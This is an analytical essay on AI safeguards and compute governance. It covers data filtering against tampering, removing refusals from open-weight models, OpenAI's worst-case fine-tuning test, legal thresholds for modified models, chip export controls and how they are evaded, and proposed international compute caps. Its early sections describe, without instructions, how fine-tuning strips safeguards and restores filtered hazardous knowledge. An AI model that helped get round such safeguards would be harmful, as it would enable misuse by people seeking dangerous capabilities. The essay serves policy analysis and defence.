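The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best safeguards added after training, according to O'Brien and colleagues. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed, they still had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing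 of dangerous topics. TamperBench didn't cover filtering, so these figures come only from the team that designed the filtering defence.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions about research papers, and the filtered models answered well when given a summary of the relevant paper with each question. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. This weakness is less serious because a person who has already found the right paper can read it without a model. Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or put together.

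Filtering also works only for some kinds of danger. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime don't depend on any particular fact. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out too, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

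Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless document could stay in the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep related knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. The finer filter slightly reduced ability in biology, and running it took a small fraction of the compute used for training.

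The figure of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, but restoring that knowledge takes much less training than the figure suggests. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. The model with the finer filter needed 13 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after training. For the document filter, the factor was only 1.5, far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and stopping points, so the advantage of filtering documents is still uncertain. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to protect a frontier model this way.

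Unexpectedly, models trained with the finer filter learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary ones. A developer could therefore combine filtering with refusal training, and an attacker who removed the refusals would still have a model that knew little about the subject.

### Unlocking knowledge and teaching it

Removing refusals gives an attacker access to knowledge the model already has. A model trained on filtered data lacks that knowledge, so the attacker has to add it. The delay formula, ln k / ln r, therefore gives very different delays for the two safeguards.

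Suppose that removing a model's refusals costs $100 and a defence raises this to $10,000, a cost multiplier of 100. An attacker with $10,000 can pay this immediately. One with $1,000 has to wait for the cost to fall tenfold, which takes 5.8 years if only chips improve, or 2.1 years if better fine-tuning methods also help and the cost falls threefold a year. Because removing refusals costs so little to begin with, even a hundredfold multiplier, which none of the defences in TamperBench seems to come close to, would hold back only people with very little money.

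Computing is also a small part of the cost of teaching a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. The longest test of the filtered models took 34 chip-hours, or about $110 at the H100 rent of September 2026. The models withstood it, so fully restoring the knowledge would cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The standard set of papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make and was deliberately kept fairly harmless. They estimate that collecting suitable text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert work.

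If the data cost $50,000, free computing would save the attacker almost nothing. An attacker with $5,000 would have to wait until the price of expert text fell to a tenth of its current level. That would take about 22 years if the price fell 10% a year, but only 2.1 years if AI tools cut it to a third each year. Nobody has measured this rate. O'Brien and colleagues also say that the link between the effort put into a dataset and the danger of a model trained on it is poorly understood.

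An attacker could also train an unfiltered model. OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which would cost about $6.9 million at the same rental price. If the cost of matching this model falls 10-fold a year, it will reach the $50,000 for the data in a little over two years. If it falls 3-fold a year, that will take about four and a half years. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, so the real wait would be longer. But the wait would end as soon as another developer published an equally capable model without the filter.

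### One altered copy serves everyone

The calculations so far assume that every attacker pays separately to remove the safeguards. But an altered model is a file that can be copied, so once one person has removed the safeguards and shared the result, others can use it without repeating the work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

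Everyone else then only needs to download the model with its safeguards already removed. The file for gpt-oss-120b is about 61 gibibytes, which takes roughly an hour and a half to download on a 100-megabit connection, and the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

Copies with dangerous knowledge added may spread less readily than copies with their refusals removed. Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, often for harmless reasons, so somebody is likely to make one and share it. Someone who has spent tens of thousands of dollars teaching a model about pathogens has less reason to give it away and more reason to fear the police. Still, a single leak would be enough for the model to spread, and the developer of the original model couldn't recall the copies.

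### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove its safeguards, and tested how much additional harm this could cause. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This budget was generous, since the top of that range would pay for the model's entire final training run at 2026 rental prices for computing.

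The team first made a version that almost never refused and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared them with other models. OpenAI judged them against its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On four outside tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model still failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and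 trouble using its tools.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but wouldn't advance them much. The team hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, which made the test stricter because it probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the specialist data were limited and the tools fairly simple. The team also didn't try to restore the biology that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got further.

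OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut back this way. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the relevant documents they could find, and much of the protection from filtering may depend on removing that much.

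Comparing a new model with existing ones also becomes a weaker test over time, because a series of releases that each add only a little to what is already available can still add up to a dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. They expect that, if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level. Their result was about one model in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the stronger open models released since.

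### Legal lines based on the cost of modification

Lawmakers have also used the size of a modification to decide who is responsible for an altered model. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the work took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The policy archive AGORA reproduces this provision in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

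At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so the $10 million test made no difference at first. If chips had improved 1.49-fold a year, the price would have fallen below $10 million after about 1.9 years. After that, the $10 million test would have determined which modifications were covered, exempting larger and larger ones.

Removing refusals costs far less than either figure, so the person who did it would not have taken on a developer's duties. The bill dealt with this mainly through duties on the original developer. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written protocol describing how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies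 that the developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded. Read literally, the bill's list of altered copies included fine-tuned ones only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This was probably a drafting error, but it excluded the cheap alterations that matter most for open-weight models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies a model as a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Those amounts of compute cost about $4.3 million and $43,000, respectively, at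 September 2026 rental prices.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider. Its *General FAQ* says that this should happen only in exceptional cases, and that these modifiers then have to document only their own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

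Someone modifying gpt-oss-120b would become a provider by using a third of the original compute, which is 700,000 H100-hours, or about $2.3 million. The attacker in OpenAI's test might have reached that threshold, depending on how many millions of dollars it spent. Ordinary tampering uses far less compute. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, which is roughly a 600th of the threshold. As fine-tuning methods improve, people will be able to make larger changes to a model without reaching it.

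Both thresholds do reasonably well at separating companies that substantially rebuild a model from the many that adapt one. They are a poor guide to danger, because removing a safeguard can cost very little, while an expensive change may only add a language such as Portuguese. They are also hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on companies' own compute figures and has no independent technical way to check them or to detect fine-tuning meant to get round a threshold. Someone who uploads an altered model under a pseudonym is unlikely to report any figure.

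That leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source models from some of its paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce those risks. Providers of open-weight models have to do most of that work before release, while they can still change the model or decide not to publish it.

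## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China, to keep Chinese companies and the Chinese military from getting the computing power that frontier models need. The approach resembles the 1990s limits on exporting whole computers, but it applies to chips, which fit in a suitcase.

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can still buy slower chips that the rules allow, buy Chinese-made chips, rent the banned chips in another country, or pay a smuggler. Each option usually costs more per useful operation than buying the best chips normally would, so the ban works partly by raising the price of compute. In the delay formula, the cost multiplier k is the premium on the cheapest option open to that buyer.

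This holds best for small orders. A smuggler who can deliver 50 servers probably can't deliver 10,000, so a developer that wants a very large cluster may be unable to buy enough servers at any price.

### The lines of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the rate of data transfer between chips. The speed threshold was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. Multiplying by length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. The data transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s).

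Nvidia designed two chips to exceed only one of these thresholds. The A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was the much faster H100 with its links slowed to the same speed. Both could do arithmetic as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It began measuring speed as total processing performance (TPP) and kept the threshold at 4,800. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a manufacturer could have sold many small, fast chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. Data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if their density reached 5.92, just under the A100's 6.0. Weaker restrictions applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600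 if their density was at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Over the 2022 lines |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Under the 2022 lines, over the 2023 ones |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Over the 2022 lines |
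| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Under the 2022 lines, over the 2023 ones |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Under the 2023 lines |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Eligible for a licence since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 896 | 6,000 | Eligible for a licence since January 2026 |

The H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it reads from memory faster. Training depends mostly on arithmetic, while generating answers for users depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, which the 2023 thresholds didn't cover. In early 2024, distributors in China quoted roughly $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20, when an H100 cost about $28,000. Per unit of arithmetic speed, the H20 therefore cost about three to three and a half times as much as the H100, which made training on it considerably more expensive. It cost less per unit of memory speed,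 so serving users was hardly more expensive.

### Limits on national totals in 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and capped the total TPP that most of them could import. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting against their country's allocation. Buyers could get around the older computer limits by linking many permitted machines, a weakness that a cap on totals addresses.

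The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The caps were never really tested. After complaints from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, then formally removed most of it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

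### Sales to China in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

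The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. Officials previously refused such licences by default. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed, the property that had made the H20 so useful, is below 6,500 GB/s. The TPP limit is barely above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, much as officials in 2000 set the limit on whole computers just above the machines due the next year.

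The rule also limits quantity. A manufacturer can ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and it can't delay American orders to fill Chinese ones. That allowance will stop growing once American customers switch to newer chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

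Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in mid-November 2026 even though it had American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer hardware is available. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, chips that are two to three years behind would provide 2.2 to 3.3 times less computing for the same money than new ones, unless the seller discounts them. Always selling China the previous generation would therefore keep the extra cost of its computing fairly steady, while a fixed limit on total processing performance (TPP) would block a growing share of the chips on the market.

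### Renting banned chips abroad

Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, which could use the chips there without bringing them to China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that most of this resulted from deliberate choices by the US government.

The law was also confusing. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But after the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some companies apparently acted as though Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could buy Blackwell chips freely. Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied. Data-centre companies headquartered elsewhere could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.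 Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to keep companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia,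 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American-owned companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers for a year, they would perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Training runs often reach around 40% of full speed, which would give roughly 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model at about the European threshold without the data centre needing a licence. Like any fixed limit, this one will allow more capable models as algorithms improve.

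The rule's early effects were large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a chip research firm's findings, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December. Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and banks suspended related loans. Before the rule, Nvidia had already begun requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

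### The price of a smuggled server

The best-documented premium is on the B300 server, which contains eight of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. *倒卖B300*, an article in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives an American factory price of about $550,000 and a series of price quotes from dealers in Shenzhen. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) cites an earlier figure from the Financial Times. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports a top price of $3.4 million for late November. The most recent quote is from the South China Morning Post, cited in 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026). The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate implied in the Caijing article.

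| Date | Quoted price | Multiple of $550,000 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.1 | TechNews |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($0.8 to $1.0 million) | 1.5 to 1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.2 million) | over 2.2 | TechNews |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | over 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | over 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
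| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | up to 6.2 | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

These are asking prices, and some of the servers don't exist. Caijing followed a middleman who spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One seller would sell a server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for future delivery. Some supposed buyers sent faked bank records. By December, dealers told the South China Morning Post that the B300 was sold out and that customers had to settle for older chips. Even servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000 by June, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

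Customers who could still rent chips in China paid far less extra than the smuggling prices suggest. B300 rents there rose nearly 10% in the weeks after mid-November, while the American rent fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, so Chinese rents rose about 18% relative to American ones. Part of the fall outside China may be due to the rule itself, since Asian data centres were looking for American customers for their capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

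### How much delay the premium buys

The next table applies the delay formula to a doubling of cost, to the roughly threefold premium on training with H20s, and to the December price of a smuggled B300 server.

| Cost multiplier k | Chips only (r = 1.49) | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 33 months | 12 months | 5.7 months | 3.2 months |
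| 5.5 | 51 months | 19 months | 8.9 months | 5 months |

Doubling the cost therefore delays a developer by nearly two years if only hardware improves, but by less than four months if the cost of a given ability falls 10-fold a year. The last row overstates the delay because servers are only part of a developer's bill. If servers account for 60% of the bill and the rest costs the same as in America, a server price 5.5 times as high multiplies the total by 3.7. The delay is then about 14 months at r = 3 and just under seven months at r = 10.

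The formula also assumes that k stays constant, but it didn't in 2026. The quoted price of a B300 server in China rose about fivefold in a year. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient that year, a given ability became about 1.7 times as expensive for someone who relied on smuggled servers. If they became 10 times as efficient, the cost fell by half. Cost friction normally weakens over time, but stricter enforcement and rising demand may have strengthened it faster than progress weakened it. The friction can't keep growing at that rate, because another fivefold rise would bring the server's price to $15 million, and buyers would switch to Chinese chips long before that.

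For the largest projects, price matters less than the number of servers for sale. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 of these servers. They would cost about $6.9 billion at the factory price and $37.5 billion at the December quote, but no dealer has that many.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on many tests. Its technical report gave the training cost as $5.576 million, and many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months and took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

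According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also leaves out staff and the upfront cost of the chips, which DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those servers were also used to train other models and run them for users. But a company with only $5.6 million couldn't have developed V3.

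The low cost of the final run was also less surprising than it looked. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the time that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. If the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls 10-fold a year, V3 should have cost 4 to 7 times less than those models. Amodei favours chip controls and runs a competing company, but this calculation doesn't depend on his views or interests.

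V3 isn't much evidence about the stricter 2023 rules either, since it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal under the 2022 limits. It does show how a restriction can encourage engineers to find a way round it. DeepSeek coped with the H800's slower links by assigning 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to moving data between chips. The same run would now fit under the limit for foreign data centres, since 758 chips of that speed could finish it in about five months.

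### What Chinese developers say they lack

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been an obstacle. A year and a half later, the technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2 attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that his team used most of its compute to serve customers, while American labs could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

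Developers have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, because it excuses weaker results and may attract state support. But admitting that a model is behind is bad advertising. The journalist Jing Yang gives a similar account from outside the companies, saying that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, have the money to buy more computing than they can get (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*).

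Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind late in the year. Under the delay formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a cost multiplier of about 2 if costs fall 3-fold a year, or about 4 if they fall 10-fold. That is close to the premium on the H20, but this could be a coincidence. Chinese companies also started later and had smaller budgets, which would lengthen the lag, while distillation from American models would shorten it.

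### Did the controls fail?

Critics argue that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, writes for investors that the restrictions may be helping Huawei and Cambricon in a way subsidies never could. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. If this shift lasts, it is a serious drawback of the controls, since a good Chinese chip would lower the premium for everyone in China at once, and American licensing rules couldn't raise it again. How soon such a chip arrives depends partly on separate controls on chipmaking equipment, such as the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines.

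Defenders of the controls reply that efficiency gains don't cancel out a chip shortage, because American companies can use the same methods on more chips. Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 10²⁵ operations, and one company can run 10²⁷ operations a year while another can run 10²⁶. The first can train 100 such models a year and the second ten. If a better algorithm cuts the requirement to a third, they can train 300 and 30. The first can still run ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many users. Greater efficiency helps the smaller company reach the ability (the access effect), but it stays behind because the larger company benefits from the same improvement (the performance effect).

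The dispute is partly about what the controls are for. They do little to stop a country from gaining a particular dangerous ability, such as help with a biological weapon, because it needs to train only one model that has it. The premiums of 2026 would delay that by months, perhaps a year. The controls are more useful against activities that constantly need a lot of computing, such as running millions of AI agents or testing thousands of research ideas. Lin's complaint about serving customers suggests they have an effect there. Open weights weaken even this advantage abroad, because a Chinese company can publish its model and let foreign cloud companies supply the chips to run it.

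Both sides are also judging controls that leaked badly. SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips go, finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, not counting the chips Nvidia made to comply with the rules (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its networking and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The rules depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale, spotting chips diverted through other countries, and preventing buyers from renting or pooling what they can't buy. Ansari points out that the controls don't themselves provide any of these abilities. After the November rule, a Shenzhen dealer still told reporters that he sold to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit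 resale*).

Enforcing the November rule should give better evidence. If Grunewald's estimate is right and the United States stopped both smuggling and foreign rentals, Chinese developers would lose almost half their computing power. By the formula, that loss should add roughly four to eight months to their lag. If their lag stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

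## Proposed international caps on training compute

Some researchers want governments to agree to cap the compute used to train any AI model. They worry that companies will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. Current European and American laws set compute thresholds that a developer may exceed if it accepts the duties that apply above them.

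An international cap on training compute would prohibit training runs above a set size, but governments could enforce it only while large runs are expensive. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can find those buildings. If a few chips in a garage were enough to train a dangerous model, the cap would still be law, but nobody could check that people obeyed it.

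### A draft treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement and try to bring in every other country.

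| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with methods on an approved list, if American and Chinese inspectors on site agree |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Running more than 16 H100s' worth of linked chips | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

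The proposed cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A training run of that size costs about $1 million. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations, so training it would have been illegal under the cap. People could still use existing models. MIRI explains that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

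The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their full speed on 8-bit numbers, they would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in 730 days. A group with sixteen unregistered chips would need two years for a forbidden run, and someone might notice before it finished.

According to Barnett, a cap like this can work only if dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor and models trained with fewer operations than the cap stay harmless. Better training methods undermine both conditions.

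### How fast the cap has to fall

Suppose that a run of 10²⁴ operations is just safe when the agreement starts, and that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor a every year. To hold ability constant, the cap after t years has to be

cap = 10²⁴ / aᵗ

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for *a*. The table also includes 10, which is closer to the middle of the estimates discussed earlier.

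| Years after the start | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If the cap falls 3-fold a year, it takes 4.2 years to reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft leaves training unrestricted. If it falls 60-fold a year, it gets there in about 13 months. After three years at the 3-fold rate, the 16 unregistered H100s could complete a forbidden run in 27 days. At the 60-fold rate, they could do it in 12 days after one year and in five minutes after three.

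Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Suppose a dangerous model takes a few months to train on 10,000 H100s when the agreement starts. The next table shows how long it would be until less hardware could train it in the same time, assuming a home computer's graphics chip is a tenth as fast as an H100.

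| Hardware | Chance of finding it | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 H100s | Low | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 16 H100s | Very low, and exempt from registration | 5.9 years | 2.8 years | 19 months |
| One home graphics chip | Practically none | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

On the slow path, governments could rely for two to four years on inspecting data centres, and use that time to develop better ways to monitor chips. On the fast path, they would have about a year at most, and the draft allows 120 days just for registering the clusters. After that, inspectors would have to visit offices, university departments and eventually homes.

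Barnett expects control through computing power to become infeasible once a single home chip can carry out a training run above the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. The table probably makes the single-chip point look closer than it is, because it considers only speed, and a home chip also has too little memory to train a large model efficiently. Barnett suggests making use of this memory constraint by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters.

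People could also join small clusters over the internet. Barnett calls this distributed training and notes that companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. The draft counts machines that work on a task together as one cluster, even if they are at separate sites, so pooling them would be illegal. But inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent group might disguise them. The old export limits on computers had the same weakness.

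### Whether efficiency would keep improving

The rates of 3 and 60 come from years in which developers had more and more computing power for experiments. A cap would reduce the number of large experiments, so progress might slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It assumes that spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many innovations help mainly in large runs also suggests that a cap could slow progress.

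The fastest estimates also reflect followers catching up with a stronger model, partly through distillation. Under a cap, people could still learn from the models that existed when it began, so the number of operations needed to match their abilities might fall quickly. The number needed to build the first superintelligence would probably fall more slowly, because there would be none to copy.

AI systems that do research themselves could reverse this. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that software alone can't drive runaway improvement. The draft lets people keep running existing models, which Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement predates the models of 2026. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would achieve far less once AI could do their work.

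Negotiation also takes time. In late 2025, MIRI imagined that an agreement might take effect one to two years later. By then, a run of 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to a late-2025 run 3 to 9 times as large at the slow rate, or 60 to 3,600 times as large at the fast one.

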